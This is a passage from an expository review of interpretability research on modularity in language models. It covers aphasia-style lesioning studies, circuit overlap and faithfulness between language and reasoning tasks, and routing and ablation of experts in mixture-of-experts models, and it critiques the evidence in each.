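The researchers trained $Q$ on pairs of sentences to place paraphrases close together in one block and sentences with the same grammatical structure close together in the other. For each of 627 new sentences, they then checked whether its nearest neighbours in a block were of the right kind. The score compares how often the two blocks find the right match, and ranges from 0 if the wrong block does just as well to 1 if the wrong block never succeeds. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, the scores for grammar and meaning were both 0.00 with whole units. A linear map raised them to 0.95 and 0.79.

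Shared words may inflate these scores, which limits them even as evidence about information. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes matching by meaning easier. Sentences with matching grammar may share words too. One set included "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and a sentence about dolphins that also contains "through", "their" and "when". A block that detected only those small words could match many such pairs.

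Retrieval shows what information a block contains, but not whether the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction of activity that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A language model might likewise have a direction that carries information about grammar and still write well without it. The paper's discussion describes testing behaviour after removing a block as a natural next step.

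### Artificial aphasias

Several studies from 2026 damage language models and compare the results with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak in short, effortful phrases with poor grammar. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If a language model had one part for grammar and another for meaning, damaging each one separately might produce a similar contrast.

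*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for such parts among attention heads, the components that work side by side in each attention step. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier also learned to recognize "model scrambles", the kind of gibberish that broken language models produce and people don't. The search for a set of heads then had three steps:

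1. Switch off each head alone and rank the heads by how much the model's answer resembles the target type of aphasia.
2. Switch off heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
3. Switch heads back on wherever the effect survives without their removal.

The researchers tried this on 11 models with two prompts and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and aphasia of any kind. It worked in 54 of 66 cases. With 101 heads switched off, one Llama model told the story of Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

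The Broca and Wernicke sets of heads overlapped heavily, so these results are weak evidence that the models have one circuit for grammar and another for coherent meaning, although the paper claims to have isolated language functions to discrete circuits. For the same model and prompt, the two sets typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

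The case for separate circuits weakens further on new prompts, where only 1 of the damaged models' 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The models were still impaired on these other tasks, typically getting 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The probability they gave to the correct answers on tests of general knowledge and history typically fell by more than half. Calling the selected heads "Broca heads" would be much like naming a transistor after the game Donkey Kong, because the search kept whichever heads produced the desired symptoms in one answer.

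The researchers also didn't find a specific way to reverse the damage. They calculated a direction for each type of aphasia by subtracting the model's average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average activity on patients' transcripts. Removing the matching direction from a damaged model got rid of the aphasia-like speech in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the answers were now scrambled. Removing a random direction also got rid of the aphasia-like speech in 50 or 51 cases.

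The directions were more specific when the researchers added them to undamaged models, a technique called steering. On new prompts, experts labelled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like after steering towards Broca's aphasia. After steering towards Wernicke's aphasia, they labelled 44 of 77 answers Wernicke-like and 13 Broca-like. The two directions were still very similar (their cosine was typically between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 would mean identical), so most of what they captured was aphasic speech in general, and a smaller component separated the two types.

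Steering therefore shows that the models can represent two styles of impaired speech separately, but not that they have separate parts for the abilities that patients have lost. A model could imitate both styles with those abilities intact.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged chosen parts of language models and looked at which symptoms followed, rather than choosing the symptoms first. In five models with about a billion weights each, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero. Another language model then checked the 112,426 outputs from the damaged models for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words and false starts.

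Damage to feed-forward components led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while damage to attention had relatively more effect on fluency and on the sound-based errors that the checklist calls phonological. This difference appeared in all three model families and held up under many checks, but it was small. The two symptom profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart, which would be less than 1 point per symptom if spread evenly. Attention and feed-forward components evidently have somewhat different functions, but neither is a module for meaning or fluency.

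Roll and colleagues found clearer differences between layers. Some grammatical symptoms, including missing function words, were most common after damage to the earliest layers. False starts and other fluency symptoms were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. These different peaks make the layers a promising place to look for a double dissociation. However, the published map scales each symptom to its own maximum, so it doesn't show whether damage at a symptom's peak left other abilities intact.

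Larger models were harder to impair. In a model with 7 billion weights, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, though damaging several layers at once did. A lack of symptoms is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing, because other layers may make up for its loss.

Both of these studies used aphasia terms mainly to describe errors. Roll and colleagues compared damaged models with patients and found that the models mostly don't resemble them. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs but 10.9% of the patients' and control speakers' texts. When experts labelled a smaller sample, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

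Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained a statistical model on data from stroke patients to predict the location of a person's brain damage from the kinds of errors they make. Then they damaged a vision-language model with 13 billion weights, recorded its errors in naming pictures and completing sentences, and used the statistical model to predict where a person with those errors would have brain damage. They compared each prediction with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

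Fridriksson and colleagues say that such a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism, but even the weaker claim of a meaningful alignment is doubtful. The prediction and the comparison both start from the same list of errors and rely on the link between errors and brain damage in people. If that link is reliable, the prediction and comparison should tend to agree wherever the errors came from. A made-up list of errors, in proportions typical of patients, would probably pass the same test.

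## Whether tasks of one kind share the same circuit

The aphasia studies damaged a model and looked for symptoms. Circuit researchers instead pick a task, find the parts of the model that do it, and compare them with the parts that do other tasks. If a model has a module for grammar, the circuits for different grammatical tasks should share many parts with one another and few with the circuits for arithmetic.

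### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's computational graph that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on one task. The graph's nodes are usually attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, where every later node can use it, so the graph has an edge from each node to every later one.

To find the edges that matter for a task, researchers write pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different right answers. The clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the altered input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score $m$ is the probability the model gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. The researchers run the model on the clean input but apply replacement ablation, which circuit research calls patching, to every edge outside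 the proposed circuit, using activity from the altered input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model will still prefer "are". The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\emptyset$ is the score when every edge carries altered activity, and $m_C$ is the score when only the circuit carries clean activity. Suppose the intact model scores 0.7, the fully altered one −0.7, and the circuit 0.49. Then $F$ is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85% of the difference.

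The circuit "suffices" only in a narrow sense. Both inputs mention a cabinet and lead up to a verb, so the edges outside the circuit still carry that information. A circuit for verb agreement contains the parts that distinguish "keys" from "key" and use the difference, but it can leave out the parts that predict that a verb comes next.

Testing edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each input and one backward pass that calculates gradients. For a single unit with activity $z$, the estimate is

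$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{altered}} - z_{\text{clean}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

The first factor is the difference in the unit's activity between the two inputs, and the second is how steeply the score changes as that activity changes. If a unit's activity is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.1, patching the unit should lower the score by about 0.2. A unit that responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of 0, so its estimated effect is also 0. This is an advantage over localizers, which select units by their response alone.

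The estimate treats the effect as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong when the effect levels off. If the score stops changing once the unit's activity rises above 2, the gradient at 3 is 0 and the formula estimates no effect, even though lowering the activity to 1 would change the score. A refinement called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

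### Two ways to compare circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of parts in either:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 20, together they contain 180 different neurons, so the overlap is 20/180, or 11%, even though each circuit shares a fifth of its neurons. A difference in size also lowers the overlap. If one circuit has 20 neurons and all of them belong to another with 100, the overlap is only 20%.

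Overlap is structural evidence. It shows which parts the circuits for two tasks share, and it counts every part equally. Cross-task faithfulness is functional evidence, which the experimenter gets by running the circuit for one task on another and measuring how much of the model's performance it recovers. Two circuits might share only a tenth of their edges and still perform each other's tasks fairly well, if the shared edges account for most of the performance on both.

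### Language form and language use

Research on the brain suggests one way circuits might divide. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and regularities of a language, such as which verb form goes with "keys". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, and an idea of what other people think. The two are separable in people, as the patients with damaged language areas showed. The paper suggests that a model might need separate mechanisms for them to use language as people do.

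The terms are awkward because "functional competence" is unrelated to functional evidence and includes "formal reasoning", meaning mathematics and logic. "Form tasks" and "use tasks" are simpler terms.

Hanna and colleagues, whose objection to localizers came up earlier, compared the circuits for five form tasks and five use tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The form tasks were:

- matching a verb to its subject
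- choosing "he" or "she"
- choosing between words such as "ever" and "never"
- naming the category that roses belong to
- forming plurals of invented nouns

The use tasks were:

- working out who received an object
- keeping track of which box an item is in
- recalling the colour of an object
- completing a date so that a war ends after it starts
- naming a country's capital

For each task, the researchers ranked the edges using attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the fewest that gave a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuits were small. The one for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and the one for object colours 3.00%.

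| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two form tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two use tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Judged by overlap, these models have no unified language circuit. Two form tasks share only slightly more edges than a form task and a use task do. When Hanna and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap, the groups did not follow the division between form and use. Overlap was higher within some narrower groups. It was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, and it averaged 0.27 among the three tasks about people and objects in a described scene.

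The use tasks were all in English, so their circuits might have contained a language circuit that blurred the comparison. To check this, the researchers added simple sums in digits and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the circuits for form tasks. Part of the overlap comes from feed-forward layers, spanning the whole depth of the model, that belong to every circuit. But when the researchers left out everything common to all the circuits, the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

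On cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits for form tasks scored higher on other form tasks than on use tasks. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five form tasks together, apart from the use tasks. The separation was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components or individual neurons instead of edges. They consider cross-task faithfulness a valid and important measure because it gives more weight to more important parts of a circuit.

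That argument is reasonable, but the separation is relative. A median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one form task typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another, so the circuit for verb agreement could not serve as a general grammar module. Larger circuits also tend to do better on other tasks, and a circuit may score well partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

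### Four domains in larger models

The strongest evidence so far for modules that nobody designed comes from Han and colleagues. They compared 46 tasks in six models trained to follow instructions, with 24 to 123 billion weights. They assigned the tasks to four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Nobody has measured which brain network many of the tasks engage, so the assignments are partly educated guesses.

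The researchers wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and kept only the pairs where a model got both right. If a model got both right in fewer than 60% of a task's pairs, they dropped the task for that model; guessing would give 25%. They then used attribution patching to rank the neurons in the feed-forward layers and took the top 0.1% for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

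The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Same-domain overlap was higher in all six models, by a factor of 3.5 to 5.9. An algorithm that was not given the domains sorted the tasks into four groups that largely matched the domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Attribution patching only estimates which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues also changed the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, when the model was given "86 + 15 =", they set those neurons to the activity they would have had for "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. These averages exclude the effect of a task's neurons on that same task, which would have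 been large because the neurons were chosen for their estimated effect on it.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains | Accuracy lost when other domains' neurons change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
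| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence that tasks of one kind share a circuit is strongest for language and formal reasoning. Changing the neurons for either does a lot of damage in its own domain and very little elsewhere, which is the pattern of a double dissociation. The evidence is much weaker for social reasoning. Changing its neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while changing neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7, and the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

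Formal reasoning has a lot of weight in the overall averages because its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be about 11% and the average loss about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar. Nine of the 20 are arithmetic, including separate tasks for adding or subtracting two or three numbers, written in digits or in words. But Han and colleagues report that less similar pairs in the domain, such as arithmetic and computer code, also share considerably more neurons than tasks from different domains do.

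The size of the damage depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value for a different problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average value. The losses within a domain shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language, from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 for social reasoning. The damage was still selective, since tasks in other domains lost only about 0.6 points. But a model that loses 1.8 points on physical reasoning can evidently do most of it without those neurons.

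The researchers had to remove more neurons to produce an effect visible in ordinary text. They asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and set 5% of its neurons to zero. Removing the language neurons left the answer physically right but full of grammatical errors, while removing the physical reasoning neurons left it grammatical but wrong. The example is vivid, but it covers only one question.

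### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hanna and colleagues found no unified set of parts for language, while Han and colleagues later found one that stands out clearly. The difference lies in the overlap between language and everything else, which was 11% in the earlier study and 1.0% in the later one. Five of the later study's eight language tasks test agreement, such as "this hat" and "these hats", and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement recruit the same units. Such similar tasks would inflate the overlap among the language tasks, but that overlap was 9.9%, lower than the 15% in the earlier study, so task similarity does not seem to explain the different findings.

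The choice of tasks matters more for reasoning. The five use tasks covered facts, dates and described scenes, so there was no particular reason to expect them all to share a circuit, and the three most similar tasks did share more. The low overlap among use tasks is therefore not evidence against separate parts for different kinds of reasoning.

Size might explain some of the difference, since the larger models may have developed a division of labour that the smaller ones lack. Within the later study, though, the ratio did not change consistently with size. The smallest model, with 24 billion weights, and one with 70 billion both had a ratio of 3.5, while a model with 32 billion had the highest, 5.9. Running the same 46 tasks on models with 2 to 8 billion weights would be a better test, at least for the tasks they can do.

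The most likely explanation is how many parts each study counted, and of what kind. Hanna's team kept adding edges until the circuit could do 85% of the job. Han's team kept only the top 0.1% of neurons and did not test whether those neurons suffice, so strictly speaking they found the most important members of a circuit rather than a whole one. They also repeated the analysis with longer lists:

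| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

With the top 5% of neurons, the figures are 14.1% and 10.2%, very close to the medians of 15% and 11% for edges in the earlier study. The match is partly luck, because neurons aren't edges and one study averages over four domains, but it suggests the two studies are compatible. The neurons that matter most to a task are largely specific to its domain, while the many that matter a little are shared much more widely.

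Han and colleagues point out that longer lists overlap more by chance. This explains only a small part of the change, because two random selections of 5% of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6%.

Whether tasks appear to share a circuit also depends on the kind of part the circuit is made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, with circuits made of neurons, for the same tasks and models. The component circuits overlapped substantially in every model, and some quite different tasks had identical circuits. Damaging another task's component circuit usually did about as much harm as damaging the task's own. The neuron circuits barely overlapped, at 19% or less, except for two closely related sets of questions. A single component can hold neurons for many purposes, so it's no surprise that most tasks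 need it.

### How much sharing makes a module

For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that each shares about 23% of its neurons with the other, and an overlap of 3.0% means that each shares about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share only about 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than random sets would, but even tasks in the same domain use mostly different neurons.

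This looks more like a family of partly overlapping sets of neurons than one fixed set that does all the work in a domain. The average doesn't show how the sets overlap. Suppose three tasks have 100 important neurons each, and each pair shares 23. All three tasks might share the same 23, forming a common core that could reasonably be called a module. Or each pair might share a different 23, with no neuron serving all three. Counting the neurons that are important for most tasks in a domain would help distinguish these possibilities.

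Changing the top language neurons can have little effect on other domains, as the definition of a module requires, but the result depends on how many neurons are changed. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 0.1% of neurons for a task lowered performance by 18.3 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, with each domain counted equally. Changing the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 and 16.6 points. A set of neurons small enough to be cleanly separable therefore contains only some of what the domain needs, because changing enough neurons to do most of the damage also harms other domains. The small set can fairly be called a module if the term doesn't imply that it contains the whole ability.

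### Similar problems or similar prompts

Tasks in one domain are often worded alike, which might explain some of the sharing. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, which consists of the question "What is the physical outcome in the following contexts?", two solved examples, and a third case for the model to label with a word such as "floats" or "sinks". Neurons that help a model compare a new case with two examples would be useful for all seven, even if those neurons had nothing to do with physics.

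Other research suggests that the circuit found for a task can depend heavily on the task's wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) put the same task into different templates and found circuits with almost no overlap. It concludes that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because the number of templates is unlimited. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 136 pairs of task variants, a circuit found with one variant often failed on the other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, some of the highest overlaps were between tasks that shared a multiple-choice format.

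*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), however, reports that 73% of a certain type of attention head that models use for a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. These heads also produced the same outputs in both cases. This shows that a change of format need not change the whole circuit. It does not contradict the other results, because a model might well recognize a task with the same heads and carry it out along different edges.

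Han and colleagues' paired inputs exclude neurons that respond only to the template. Both versions of a problem use the same template, so these neurons have the same activity in both, and their estimated effect is 0. The paired inputs don't exclude neurons that carry out the procedure the template calls for. In the physical reasoning tasks, comparing the new case with the examples leads to different labels in the two versions, so neurons that do the comparing would still be included.

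The pairs can also pick out neurons involved in the wrong step. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and only the question changes, from which conclusion is right to which is wrong. Neurons that work out the conclusion may be equally active in both versions and so score 0, while those that register "right" or "wrong" would score highly. The same goes for a physical task that asks which of two objects is easier to stack and then which is harder. The researchers also measured neurons only at the last token before the answer, so they would miss any that were active only earlier in the prompt.

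Han and colleagues first addressed the worry about similar prompts by running the same analysis on GPT-2, a small, old model with 124 million weights. It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The last three scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing because the model tended to give the same answer to both versions. The four-way division did not appear. The overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, but leaving out the language tasks reduced this to 1.57, which was of borderline statistical significance. They conclude that the division depends on the model being able to solve the problems and is not built into the data.

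This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any model reading these prompts would produce the same pattern, but format could still play a role. GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, and probably could neither use two solved examples to label a third case nor reason about physics. If the larger models had neurons for using such examples, GPT-2 would lack those too.

The second check compared the neurons with the text of the prompts. The researchers used four measures of task similarity and grouped the tasks by each one.

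| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Meaning of whole sentences | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of the words | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own vectors for the tokens | 0.04 |

Neuron overlap recovered the domains much better than any measure of the text. Across all 1,035 pairs of tasks, belonging to the same domain predicted higher overlap even after the researchers controlled for text similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three cruder measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with the measure of sentence meaning. A more complete measure might reduce it further, because none of the four was designed to capture a prompt's layout or the procedure it calls for. The analysis also left out the answers, which tend to be alike within a domain. Answers in arithmetic, for example, are numbers.

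Shared words alone therefore explain the overlap within the four domains poorly, but a shared format could still account for part of it, especially in physical reasoning. The existing tasks can be used to test this, because two of the physical reasoning tasks don't use the common template, and three of the social ones also give two solved examples before the question. If the task about floating and sinking shares more neurons with a moral judgement in the same format than with a question about stacking bricks, the format contributes more to the overlap than the physics does.

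## Where a router sends each task, and what removing experts shows

Han and colleagues had to rank more than a million neurons to find the ones each task relies on. A mixture-of-experts model seems to make the search much easier. Its layers are already divided into sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only a few of them, and anyone running the model can record which ones. Many of the largest language models now have this design, mainly because it saves computation, since a model can hold a huge number of weights and use only a small share of them on each token.

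The word "expert" is another wishful mnemonic. Developers don't normally assign the experts to subjects, and whatever division of labour exists emerges in training. (MiCRo, a model whose developers imposed one, belongs to the next section.)

### One token's path through a layer

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many, along with a small network called the router. For a token with activity $x$, the router gives each expert $i$ a score $s_i$, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and picks the $k$ experts with the highest weights. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

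$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad \text{where} \quad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "enzyme", the router scores the experts 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the router picks the first two experts. If one coordinate of the output is 3 for the first expert and −1 for the second, the layer adds 0.64 × 3 − 0.24 × 1, or about 1.7, to that coordinate of the residual stream. Many models first rescale the chosen weights to sum to 1, which here would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

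Real layers are larger. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that several of the studies below examine, has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, and each layer uses eight of them per token. Every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. Developers usually penalize uneven use of experts during training, because routers otherwise tend to rely on a few and leave the rest untrained.

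Researchers can remove an expert in two ways. If they set the first expert's output to zero, "enzyme" gets only the second expert's contribution. If they mask the first expert by making its score extremely low, the router picks the second and third experts instead. Masking is the gentler test because another expert replaces the one removed.

A model doesn't necessarily have a mathematics module and a law module just because its router sends mathematical text to some experts and legal text to others. Routing shows only which experts a task engages, and a module must also be needed for its own task more than for others. The router also may not send the two kinds of text to different experts in the first place. Routing does rule out some experts, because one that the router doesn't pick contributes nothing to that token in that layer.

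### The same few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built HRM, tested the first step of the argument in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They gave three models the MMLU questions and sorted the 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they listed the experts with the highest average weight in each layer, including as many experts as the model uses per token.

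The lists were nearly the same for every domain. The average overlap, measured the same way as for circuits, was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so the lists for a typical pair of domains in Qwen3-30B-A3B were either identical or differed by one expert. Two random lists of eight from 128 would have an overlap of about 0.03. The lowest figure for any model was 0.53, in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

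Wang and colleagues call the experts that rank consistently high across domains a "Standing Committee". A layer's committee had between one and five members, which received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. In a small case study, committee members tended to process words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while the router spread technical terms over many other experts.

However, the researchers recorded routing at the last token of each question unless they specified otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, often with "Answer" and a colon, and the model's task at that point is always to produce a letter. The router may have sent "mitochondrion" and "plaintiff" to quite different experts earlier in the prompt, but routing at the last token would not show this. The overlap of 0.87 is therefore good evidence that the models use the same experts to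 produce an answer, but much weaker evidence that they use the same experts to work it out.

A second experiment gives some support to this worry. The researchers looked for committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite using web text in ten languages, which has no answer format. They again found small committees in every layer they reported. In 6 of the 14 layers, the web-text committee had no expert in common with the MMLU committee, and in the other 8 they shared one. This overlap is more than chance would produce in groups this small, but a committee whose membership depends so much on the text is not a fixed core of the model.

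The team also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. The committee therefore matters to the model's performance, but a model that had lost only its knowledge could still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Scores this far below guessing suggest that masking broke the model's ability to give an answer in the expected form. The team acknowledges that it did not systematically compare these results with masking random experts, or others that the model uses equally often.

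### Narrow jobs, and many of them

Averages over whole subjects could also miss finer specialization. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) replaced one word in a sentence with either a similar or a dissimilar one. The overlap in experts varied with how similar the words were, so routing depends on meaning to some extent.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked what individual experts do. A router may pick an expert whose output is close to zero, so they looked for the passages in which each expert changed the residual stream most, measured by the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight. A language model read 20 of these passages for each expert and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to judge which of 20 other passages the expert had been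 active on.

The labels describe narrow jobs. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another completes phrases from patents and legal documents. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in broad fields such as biology or simple processors of particular tokens.

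Their numerical evidence that the specialization is "fine-grained" is weaker than their examples. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. But merging categories can only hide differences between two distributions, so finer clusters would tend to show larger differences for almost any set of experts.

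To test the labels, the team used them to write 20 new sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE, with a trigger word and a target word in every sentence. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. This is weak evidence, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so any active expert that favoured the target at all would qualify. The control is more informative, because on sentences written for other experts, the router didn't pick the expert in 80% of cases. The labels evidently predict something about when an expert is active, but the team didn't remove any experts to see whether the model needed them.

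A label based on the cases where an expert responds most strongly may also leave out most of what it does. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied the whole range of things that lead a router to pick an expert in *RouterInterp*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. They sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's features fell into.

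An expert that specialized in one domain would score 1. If the features were spread at random over 50 equal groups, the score would be about 16.6. The average was 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization, meaning that an expert specializes in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics.

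They give two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The penalty for uneven use also discourages the router from sending a whole batch of similar text to one expert, so it has to spread related topics across experts.

The exact count depends on how finely the features are grouped. An expert for legal text could score 3 if contracts, courts and patents were separate groups. But for most experts, a score of 11 out of a possible 20 would be hard to explain by fine grouping, and the published examples include topics with no plausible connection.

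The two studies' scores seem to conflict, but their tests were very different. Most of the labels from Herbst's team scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines how often a "yes" is correct with the share of true cases found. In *RouterInterp*, the same labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while the team's own method scored 0.49 and 0.60. Half the passages in the earlier test by Herbst's team were positive, so a judge who always said "yes" would have scored 0.67. Only 15% were positive in the *RouterInterp* test, so the same judge would have scored 0.26. The *RouterInterp* test also used stricter criteria for a match.

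The results are consistent with each other if an expert is most active on one task but also handles many others. If so, the label "the LaTeX bracket expert" may correctly name the task on which an expert is most active but leave out the others. The same applies to any expert that looks like a language or mathematics specialist, since frequent use on Spanish text doesn't show that an expert handles only Spanish.

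### Busy experts aren't always important ones

The second step of the tempting argument infers how much an expert is needed from how much it is used. Developers who want a smaller model often make this inference when they delete the experts that seem least active. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether measures of an expert's activity predict the effect of removing it.

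They measured importance by the rise in the model's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct next token. The unit is the nat. If the loss rises by 1 nat, $p$ falls to $1/e$ of its previous value, or about 37%. A rise of 0.1 nats takes it to about 90%. The importance of expert $i$ for one token is

$$\Delta L_i = L_{\text{without } i} - L_{\text{intact}}.$$

The researchers tried four statistics, each calculated over a large body of text: how often the router picks an expert, the expert's average weight when picked, the average size of its output, and how much its activity varies. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, removed the highest-ranked and then the lowest-ranked, and compared the damage. They did this for each statistic at five layers in each of three models, for a total of 60 tests.

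No statistic passed both significance tests in any of them. The threshold was strict to allow for the number of comparisons. The effects were small and often changed direction between layers.

They then ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on that token. This ranking predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the average difference in damage was 0.231 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the higher weight would have been more important at about 59% of positions. The weight did not reliably predict the damage in the other two models.

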